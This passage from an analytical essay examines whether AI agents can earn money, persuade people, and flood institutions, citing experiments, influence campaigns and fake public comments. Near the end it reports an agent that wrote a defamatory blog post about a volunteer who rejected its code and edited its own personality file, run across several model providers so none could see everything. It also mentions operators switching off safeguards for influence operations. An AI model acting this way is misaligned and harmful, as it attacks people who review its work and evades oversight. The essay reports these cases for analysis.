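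The largest experiment is iLands, a platform that opened in July 2026 and lets anyone create an agent with a personality and a budget. The agents offer services to strangers by email and can spend what they earn on computing. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists offers ranging from checking an article's facts for $20 to explaining what an AI agent is. The philosopher Jeff Sebo received about 40 of the agents' emails in a week, most of them asking for money or paid work. One agent sent journalists a tip that almost nobody was buying what AI agents were selling.

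Smith (2026) posted figures from the platform's founder, Kaixin Tang. In September, the platform had more than 27,000 agents, which started with $3 to $10 of credit and spent an average of about 23 cents a day. Only 173 had run out of credit and become dormant, but this doesn't show that the agents were supporting themselves. At the average rate, the starting credit lasts 13 to 43 days, and Tang said the company was covering a lot of the cost. To support themselves, the agents would together have had to bring in about $6,200 a day from outside.

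iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* advertises much smaller earnings. It features agents that made $25 for a history of a railway tunnel, $20 for a game and $105 for helping a business get noticed locally. These are hand-picked successes from a platform with 77,508 active agents on 23 October. The company had counted more than 89,000 agents earlier that month, according to Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad*. Some agents may have run out of money in between, or the two figures may count different things.

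Some customers were paying for the novelty. An iLands agent called Pip wrote to the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin looking for small jobs. newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία* reports that when Shevlin posted the email on X, one reader offered Pip $20 of work and another paid it $50 to describe what being an AI agent is like. Few people will pay for such a description once they have read several. Another agent, Wren, asked a Long Island newspaper for $75 for a 700-word article. Dagens PS reports that by late September Wren had earned nothing and had enough money left for five days.

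*I gave my AI agent $50* reports a better result. The owner challenged an agent called Earendel to earn $750 for its own computer, and says it succeeded. On its first day, the agent released a free set of prompts (instructions to paste into a chatbot), and one person chose to pay, which brought in $3.55. The next day, the owner's post about the experiment got more than 200,000 views on Reddit, and eight people paid for the free product. The agent made the product, but its owner found much of the audience, and some of the payments were more like donations than purchases.

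Qu and colleagues mention an agent that better supports the optimists' case. It published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, without needing anyone to hire it. That figure doesn't subtract costs, though, and the advertisers or platforms behind such payments can stop paying for mass-produced posts. Freelance work is harder to automate. In 2025 one of the best agents completed only 2.5% of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. Models have improved greatly since then, so that score is a poor guide to what agents could earn today.

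The evidence on costs supports scepticism less than the evidence on earnings does. Sami spent $30 a day, about 130 times as much as the average iLands agent. At the iLands average, one $20 job covers nearly three months of costs. Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* notes that agents there often choose a cheap DeepSeek model to make their money last. An agent that uses a cheap model and runs it rarely will usually do worse work, but it needs very few customers. If computing keeps getting cheaper, even a business that earns little could keep an agent running.

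### How an agent holds money

An agent can hold money in two ways. The first is a cryptocurrency wallet that the agent controls, which would let it outlast its owner. Spending from the wallet requires only its secret key, with no check that the spender is a person. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) expects agents to try out financial transactions this way before they reach conventional finance, where customers must open an account and pass identity checks. The second is delegated money, which wouldn't let an agent outlast its owner because the agent spends from a card or account that a person remains responsible for.

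Companies have mostly been building the second kind. In July 2026, Osmonbekov (2026) reported the view that agents could not fully join the online economy until someone solved payments and liability. Several companies worked on payments in 2026:

- In August, Cloudflare announced wallets that an owner can fund for each agent, with a list of approved sellers and a maximum payment. According to *Cloudflare дала ИИ-агентам кошельки* (2026), most of their functions were still to come.
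- OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets agents shop with a card saved in the app. Tolomia, in *OpenAI is launching a payment wallet to let its AI agents shop*, reports that users must be adults with a US billing address and a US card.
- MoonPay (2026) offers a virtual Mastercard that draws on the user's cryptocurrency. The user has to pass an identity check to get it and can withdraw the agent's authority at any time.

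Visa has gone further by helping agents earn money. Its experimental wallet, announced in November, lets agents do paid tasks such as surveys and market research, according to The Block's *Visa launches experimental AI agent wallet for eligible US users* (2026). They receive a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. One marketplace listed just over 25 tasks for them, at $10 to $50 each, and pays only for work the buyer accepts. The owner must verify the agent with a US Visa card. According to CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD*, by default the agent also has to ask the owner before every payment and can't raise its own spending limit.

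Agents are already making many small purchases. Cloudflare's wallets for agents use x402, a protocol that lets websites charge agents for each request. It has handled more than 160 million payments worth $41.2 million in total, or about 26 cents each. These payments show that software can spend money easily, but they don't show whether any of it earned the money it spent.

Delegated money makes an agent more useful but not independent, because the owner or the card company can cut it off. An agent with its own wallet avoids that problem, but it still has to use services that require a phone number, an identity document or an ordinary card. Mythos 5, for example, needed to pay for a phone number. Rules requiring honesty further limit how an agent can earn money. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) includes an email from an agent that had 24 hours to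 turn $4.75 into $10. Its rules barred it from using its operator's identity, forging documents, getting round identity checks or claiming to be human. An agent willing to break those rules would have many more ways to earn money, including fraud.

### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would give an agent a fixed sum and its own wallet and leave it alone for a year. Its owner could not advertise it, lend it an account or top up its balance, and it would have to pay the market price for its model and servers. An independent auditor would need to check where its income came from, because public cryptocurrency records show that money arrived but not whether it came from a satisfied customer, someone who found the project amusing, or the owner.

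If the agent made a surplus for the whole year and replaced the accounts and servers it lost, that would show it can keep itself running. To show that such agents can spread, it would then have to pay for a copy that also broke even, while people tried to shut both down. Sceptics would have a strong case if dozens of agents using the best available models went broke under these conditions, particularly if this kept happening as computing became cheaper. One success among dozens would weaken that case, because the surviving agent could pay for another copy.

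## Do automated accounts change what people think and do?

An agent that can't cover its own costs may still be worth paying for if it changes minds, for example to a government that wants to influence a foreign election. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) lists what an influence campaign needs: a model that writes realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that the text affects. Models now write well and anyone can download one, so most of the disagreement is about whether the text reaches people and affects them. An agent may be persuasive but fail to get anyone to read its posts. People it does persuade may go back to their old opinion or never act on the new one.

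### Persuading someone who is listening

Most experiments on this question use the same basic design. People rate how far they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chat by text with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. A 10-point effect could mean that everybody moved 10 points or that a few people moved a long way, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people switched sides.

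In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models in more than 91,000 conversations with British adults about 707 political issues. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.3 points, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, which supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's doubts about personalisation. The researchers estimated that a model combining every method that helped could move people's views by about 16 points, or 26 points if they initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the checkable claims made under those conditions were inaccurate.

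The same study suggests that a campaign doesn't need the best models. The researchers had a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, so a campaign avoiding OpenAI would have to build a replacement.

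Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. In a similar experiment in Massachusetts, on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points, perhaps because people had thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump.

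Nature Asia (2025) points out that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in real politics. A warning could make people more wary, so a disguised agent might be more persuasive. But participants who know they are in a study may also pay more attention than they would to a stranger online.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

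| Human persuaders | Who they were | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | The 87 best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
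| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours of coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers found no individual who was reliably more persuasive than the AI. In the last experiment, they tested whether it could also persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate after the conversation. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p. The sums were tiny and the researchers had only just handed them over, so someone asked for £50 of their own might well respond differently.

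### What an agent loses by posing as a person

The AI won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very poor at telling when their partner was making things up.

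If an account claimed to belong to a neighbour, writing 300 words in under a second would quickly expose it. A disguised agent therefore has to give up the advantage that made AI better than the experts, and participants rated the slower AI as more human. The superhuman results apply best to AI that people know is AI, such as a chatbot or a political campaign's automated text service. Some campaigns reportedly already hold such text conversations with voters.

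A disguised agent could still be very useful to whoever ran it, because the slower AI was about as persuasive as a coached debater and anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies. This is stronger evidence that agents can replace human helpers than that they can persuade people who try to resist.

These experiments leave the swarm argument mostly untested, because it concerns accounts that spend months making friends and then fake a consensus. Participants talked to one stranger for about 15 minutes or less. Familiarity might make an agent much more persuasive, but the residents it targeted would also have real friends. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts.

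An unpublished University of Zurich experiment studied disguised AI among real users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can mark replies that changed their view. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) cites the experiment's draft report as indicating that AI comments can be more persuasive than people's, especially when personalised.

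The researchers did not tell the forum's members that AI had written the comments, so members could not refuse to take part. The results are also weak evidence about ordinary social media, because people on ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them and most social media users have not. Marking a reply takes little effort, and someone may do it out of politeness or to reward good writing. The mark also doesn't show what the person thinks a month later. The apparent benefit of personalisation is hard to reconcile with the very small one found in much larger controlled experiments. At most, the Reddit result suggests that disguised AI can persuade people who have invited others to change their minds.

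### Campaigns that agents ran

In September 2026, the New York Times reported on influence campaigns in which agents did much of the work. According to its article, which The Indian Express carried, US officials and security researchers traced two state-backed campaigns, one to Iran and one to China, and two others to private companies in Israel. The operators used Chinese open-weight models to create hundreds of agents, which opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted about politics and current events.

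People still made the most important decisions. They started the campaigns, chose the models and, in most cases, switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts or manipulating discussions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among the misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. No supplier could disrupt campaigns that ran on open-weight models in the same way.

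Olejnik distinguishes three grades of automation, which help to show how much had changed:

| Grade | What people do | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Direct all the content | Helps them write it |
| Semi-automated | Set the strategy and review the output | Writes within fixed limits |
| Fully automated | Leave the system to run | Writes, replies and adapts in a continuous loop, often learning from the response |

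In 2025, he thought campaigns were at a stage where people approved content and simple bots distributed it. The 2026 campaigns had apparently moved to somewhere between semi-automated and fully automated, since the agents set up accounts and posted with very little human involvement. Agents can do this without learning which messages work, and a system that improved itself by learning that would be a bigger step. A News relays the description of the campaigns as relatively crude, but significant because they automated work that used to need many people.

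Olejnik's own experiment shows why writing is no longer the difficult part. He had four small models, which could run on ordinary hardware, play eight political characters, such as an aggressive, sarcastic man or woman of the far right. They wrote 11,520 replies to discussions from ChangeMyView and never refused. The replies matched their assigned characters well, typically scoring a little over 4 out of 5. When the models had to answer a counter-argument, the share of replies from the far-left and far-right characters that were graded as extreme rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%. However, one of the four models did all the grading, and no people checked it. The experiment shows that small models can stay in character, but Olejnik posted nothing online and did not measure persuasion, so it does not show whether people would believe the replies.

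The Iranian campaign particularly concerned the officials and researchers. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, shared popular memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. Nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of 2026.

A network that Meta removed from Facebook and Instagram makes that number look less like the result of mass production. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), citing Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), describes four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that posed as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. This is probably the same campaign, judging by the disguise, the target and the number of followers.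 If so, its Instagram accounts averaged at least 2,500 followers each, and a handful of people could have run all 35 accounts by hand.

IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, used many more accounts, apparently with much less success. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 social media accounts and given agents control of them, though only about 1,000 worked. The agents used the Chinese model DeepSeek and commented on posts to attract engagement before Israel's elections. They published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Sellek said the accounts had not been very successful, and that IntelEye was doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards.

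Sellek has an obvious reason to play down the effect of accounts that posted about an election. Their posts argued for both sides, which fits his claim that he was running a test better than it fits a campaign for one candidate, although someone who wanted to inflame an argument might do the same. Even so, 1,000 working accounts got little engagement and 35 had tens of thousands of followers, which suggests that having more accounts does not by itself bring a larger audience, as sceptics who stress that attention is scarce would expect.

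Follower numbers are a poor measure of influence. Someone can follow an account for its funny memes with one tap, and may scroll past everything else it publishes. Some followers may also be automated. The large effects in the experiments came from conversations in which both sides wrote several messages, and a meme is much closer to the static texts that worked less well.

### How long the change lasts

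Much of the persuasive effect fades within a month. About a third remained in Lin and colleagues' experiment, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in Hackenburg and colleagues'. The comparison with debaters and canvassers has the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 people rated their opinions again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausibly anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance. They also gave people from the donation experiment another £1 about four and a half months later, and could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

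If a campaign reaches people a week before an election, the effect only has to last a week. The campaign could also use agents to contact the same people repeatedly at low cost. Researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, strengthen it or just annoy people.

In real elections, political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai, who cite the political scientists Kalla and Broockman. Voters hear from both sides and can ignore either, whereas participants in the experiments were paid to give one side several minutes of attention. If the same limits apply to AI, the effect of 2 to 3 points that Lin and colleagues measured would be considerably smaller outside a survey.

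But canvassing may be a better comparison than advertising. Some field experiments have found that long conversations with human canvassers durably change political attitudes. Campaigns have used this method sparingly because it takes so much labour, most of which an agent removes. People must still be willing to have the conversation, though. They may give a canvasser at the door a few minutes out of politeness, but an unknown account is much easier to ignore.

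### Getting people to act

Persuasion may change what people do without changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signatures counted only if people signed on a separate website with their name and email address. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. These figures are shares of people, unlike the results for opinion, which are average shifts.

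Filling the conversation with information about the issue changed opinions the most, but of the eight strategies it was the least effective at getting people to sign. It still raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, while letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it but had not yet acted.

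This matters for the Iranian accounts, because people who follow someone for anti-Republican memes probably dislike the Republican Party already. Few of them need persuading, but many might sign a petition, donate or turn up at an event. However, signing a petition is easy, and the result may not hold for actions that take an evening or involve risk. The participants were also paid to talk to the AI, and the researchers suspect that getting people to engage is a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique.

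### From 80,000 followers to 120 minds

An invented example shows how much depends on getting people to engage. Suppose a campaign's accounts have 80,000 followers, 5% of them hold a real conversation with an agent, and 3 in every 100 of those people change their minds:

80,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 120

The last step treats a 3-point shift as a 3-point change in the share of people holding an opinion. Lin and colleagues measured average movement along a scale, which could come from many people liking a candidate slightly more without anyone changing their vote, so 120 is a generous estimate in that respect. The table changes one assumption at a time.

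| Assumption | Minds changed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 120 |
| 0.1% of followers converse | 2 |
| 20% of followers converse | 480 |
| 1 in 100 of those who converse changes their mind | 40 |
| 13 in 100 change their minds | 520 |
| Only a third of the effect is left after a month | 40 |
| Only 14% is left after 5 to 10 months | 17 |

The calculation multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the result. The share of followers who converse is the most important assumption because it is the most uncertain. Experiments narrow down the persuasive effect and how fast it fades, but they pay people to have the conversation, so they don't show how many followers would have it unpaid. Guesses of 0.1% and 20% for this share give results that differ by a factor of 200.

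The example leaves out people who read an exchange without joining in. If an agent argues with one resident while a hundred others watch, most of its influence may be on those watching, and accounts that fake a consensus rely on this. The example also counts only changed minds, not actions. If the 4,000 people who conversed responded to a petition as the paid participants did, the campaign would gain about 500 to 800 extra signatures. Even 120 changed minds could decide a vote in a small town, though almost certainly not if they were scattered across the United States.

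No study has measured how many people talk to automated accounts in ordinary life, or what those people think and do months later compared with similar people who never met one. Researchers could do this without repeating the ethical fault of the Reddit experiment. They could ask several thousand social media users to agree that some accounts they meet over the next six months may be automated, then randomly choose which users the accounts approach. Volunteers may be more suspicious or curious than other people, so the result would still be imperfect. Platforms could supply part of the answer sooner. When Meta removes a network, it could publish the number of genuine users who replied to the accounts and the number who exchanged more than two or three messages with them, alongside the number of followers.

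## Can automated messages and filings move or overwhelm institutions?

A campaign that fails to change public opinion can still succeed if officials believe the public supports it. Councils, regulators and legislators cannot ask everybody, so they judge public opinion partly by who writes to them. A careful letter used to take an evening to write, which showed that the writer cared, but an agent can now produce one in seconds for almost nothing.

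An invented example shows how much information officials lose. Suppose the council deciding whether to close the street beside the school thinks there is a 50% chance that residents are strongly opposed. In the past, a flood of letters arrived 90% of the time when opposition was strong and 5% of the time when it wasn't, so a flood implied a 95% chance of strong opposition. Now suppose agents make letters so easy to produce that a flood arrives 60% of the time even when residents hardly mind. A flood would then imply only a 60% chance of strong opposition, not much higher than the council's initial 50%.

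Automated messages can also exhaust staff who must read every one. At two minutes each, 20,000 emails would occupy one person for about 17 working weeks. When a single person controls a decision, an agent can pressure that person without sending many messages.

### False signals of public opinion

People were faking public comments before language models could write them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster access. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021). According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, a secret campaign by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments, and a single college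 student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million. CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021) adds that half a million fake letters went to Congress.

The broadband companies had hired marketing firms that collect people's details, some by offering prizes in return. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) puts the firms' fees at more than $4 million, or about 50 cents per comment, and says investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. The FCC did repeal the rules, but its chairman already favoured repeal and there were fakes on both sides, so the case is poor evidence that fake comments change decisions, though it does show that a campaign can produce millions of them without AI. Language models can write a million letters that each give a different reason, which are much harder for an investigator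 to find than a million copies of one letter.

In 2020, two Cornell political scientists, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, tested whether legislators would treat machine-written letters differently. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers gave some of these to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, as examples to imitate. They then sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Kreps and Kriner reported for Brookings that response rates differed by only 2% overall, and not at all on three of the six issues.

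Some of the letters contained mistakes. Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* quotes a puzzled reply to "Rebecca", who had described herself as a single father. Current models would rarely make such mistakes, so this early result probably understates how well machine-written letters pass as human today. But a reply shows only that an office thought a letter deserved an answer. The experiment did not measure votes, and each legislator got four or five emails on average, far too few to overwhelm an office.

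In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while an agenda item normally attracts a handful. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) cites agency insiders who thought the emails almost certainly influenced the decision.

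It is unclear how many of the emails were false. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five answers. Two confirmed their emails and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of false emails could be from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that people had forgotten, and denied that AI wrote the letters. He also said the company had contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4% responded, which is believable for an honest campaign. Other details look worse for CiviClick, such as an email thanking the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted.

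It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article and has an interest in people believing it. The board faced other pressures too. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the US attorney in Los Angeles had warned he would challenge such measures in court. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* notes that about 250 people joined the board's meeting, many of them worried about costs, and that a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) describes speaker after speaker complaining of "forced electrification", although the rules did not ban anything.

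After rejecting the rules, the board voted 7–4 to consider milder ones, with members citing costs and the electricity grid, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. The emails decided the outcome if they persuaded two of the seven members who voted no, but the threat of a lawsuit might also have persuaded those members.

A campaign may need far fewer letters in places where few people normally write. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a business group paid for at least 85 letters about a similar rule, which a software company sent to air regulators around San Francisco. Staff noted the apparent local opposition and recommended a year's delay. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written the letters in their names, while the business group denied using AI.

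A case in New Mexico shows what an agency can learn from its own records. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, analysed 17,419 comments on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise*, gives the results:

| Group of comments | Number | Where they came from |
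|---|---|---|
| The same form letter in favour | 10,000 to 10,600 | About 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent one comment |
| Mostly opposed | About 4,700 | 17 internet addresses |
| In the names of officials, local governments and organisations | 22 | One computer |

Several of the officials said they had not authorised the comments in their names. The first two groups are harder to interpret. Most of the form letters may have come from people who agreed with them, but some residents said that after they met the project's canvassers, their names appeared on such letters without permission. An average of 276 comments per address looks suspicious, though an opposition group's website could have forwarded them on behalf of real people. Torrez wrote that the data did not establish who was responsible for any particular comment. Without the first two groups, only about 2,100 to 2,700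 comments would remain.

Nobody has shown that a language model wrote the comments in any of these three cases, let alone that an agent ran the campaign. Planning Magazine goes beyond the evidence when it says AI agents are influencing votes in Los Angeles. The cases do show that officials accept thousands of messages without knowing who sent them. An agent with an email account could exploit the same weakness for much less than 50 cents a comment. As the petition experiments suggest, it could also recruit real people, whose comments would be genuine.

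### Staff who have to read everything

curl is a free program that a great deal of other software uses to transfer data. From April 2019 the project paid people who found security flaws in it, a system known as a bug bounty. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments on 31 January 2026, which he described in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". People were sending long, confident reports, often written by AI, about flaws that did not exist. Stenberg wrote that they took "a serious mental toll" and sometimes a long time to disprove.

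The bounty made bad reports profitable. Sending one makes financial sense if

p × B > c

where p is the chance that the project pays, B is the reward and c is the cost of preparing the report. Suppose the reward is $1,000. Someone who has to put in $200 worth of work needs at least a 20% chance of being right. If an agent can write the report for $1, a 0.1% chance is enough, and the project may have to read a thousand reports to find one real flaw.

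Before ending the bounty, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He also banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. Ending the bounty reduced the monetary part of B to zero. According to the project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the rewards gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, and rejecting everything written by AI would have discarded those too.

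Even an honest bug report can waste a maintainer's time if a model has padded it. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher complains that such reports contain guesses about causes and unhelpful suggestions for fixes. He would prefer that they include only what the person did, what they expected, what happened and the exact error.

Public offices have less freedom than curl to refuse submissions. California law gives agencies ten days to respond to a request for public records. *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the vice mayor of Vacaville, California, said AI-generated requests were slowing the city's answers to residents. The article also mentions Objector.ai, a British service that finds grounds for objecting to a planning application and writes the objection. Its customers may be neighbours with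 real grievances, but the planning office still has more to read. An agent can also add to an office's workload without anyone intending it to, as Anthropic's agent did with the false police tip.

Kyle Kingsbury, who helps run a community on the social network Mastodon, described a similar burden in 2025. New members had to apply for an account, and he strongly suspected that a marketing campaign was using a language model to write plausible applications and then post advertising. He said he had neither the time nor the emotional energy to screen them all (Willison, 2025). These complaints from people doing the work don't show how common the problem is, though curl's decision to end a programme it had run for nearly seven years is stronger evidence than a complaint.

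### Pressure on one person

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in Python. PC Gamer reports that the project's volunteers were already facing a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's "prejudice".

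404 Media reports that the post, of about 1,100 words, named Shambaugh and accused him of "gatekeeping". The agent had researched him but got some facts wrong. It later published an apology but left the post online. A second AI error then affected Shambaugh when the news site Ars Technica had to withdraw an article about the affair because it contained quotations that an AI had invented.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to Shambaugh's account of what the operator told him, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and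 the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog often, and claimed to have supervised it mostly with replies of five to ten words. When it asked about comments on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

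The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions "Don't stand down" and not to be an asshole. Nothing in the file mentioned attacking anyone. The operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared, because the agent could edit the file.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an agent. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a long break and produced its posts faster than a person could have researched them, which supports the first explanation. But the operator is anonymous, could have invented the personality file, and was able to message the agent throughout. Even if the first explanation is correct, the agent was only semi-autonomous.

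Shambaugh did not give in to the attack, and his long account of it reached a large audience. A less confident volunteer, or one whose employer had read the post, might have accepted the code or stopped reviewing requests, and outsiders might never have learned why. Moderators, journal editors and planning officers are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. A project could protect its reviewers by announcing rejections in its own name, though contributors would then find it harder to question a bad decision.

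### Whom the defences shut out

Institutions will adapt, as sceptics expect, and some already have, but most of their defences also block some of the people they are supposed to serve.

Kingsbury argues in *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* that moderators can't reliably reject machine-written applications without also rejecting real people looking for a community. A filter for AI-written prose would also catch an immigrant who used a chatbot to correct her English, and a filter for identical letters would catch union members who all signed the text their union sent them.

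Fees put back some of the cost that agents removed. Suppose curl had kept its bounty but asked for a $20 deposit, which it returned if the flaw was real. With a deposit D, a report would make financial sense if

p × B > c + (1 − p) × D

In the earlier example, the deposit raises the chance of success needed to make a report worth sending from 0.1% to about 2% for the agent's user, but only from 20% to about 22% for the careful researcher. A refundable deposit therefore discourages careless reports much more than good ones, but it still shuts out a student who can't spare $20 or has no way to pay online. For public comments, even a small fee would mean charging people to be heard by their own government. Courts that charge for filings often waive the fee for people who can't afford it, but someone then has to check the waiver requests, which agents can also write.

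Identity checks make it harder to use a name without permission, so they would have helped most in New Mexico, where officials found comments submitted in their own names. The South Coast district is considering a secure website for comments, and the Bay Area district has indicated that it may replace email with one. Identity checks would also discourage comments from tenants who want to complain about a powerful landlord and from people without internet access or documents. Proof-of-personhood schemes, which aim to show that someone is a real person without revealing their identity, might make commenting easier for some of them.

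Trusting people with an established reputation takes less work than checking documents, but May points out that people who built a reputation before AI could imitate one keep it, while newcomers now have to do more to earn one. The young programmer matplotlib's maintainers wanted to attract with an easy task is one of these newcomers.

Institutions can also use AI. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch in which AI helped write replies to constituents, and concludes that more personal and responsive replies can increase trust. A model could also sort 20,000 letters by subject in minutes, which would reduce the staff's workload, but they still wouldn't know how many of the senders were real people. The summary could omit a resident whose problem fits none of the usual subjects, and a letter could contain a prompt injection.

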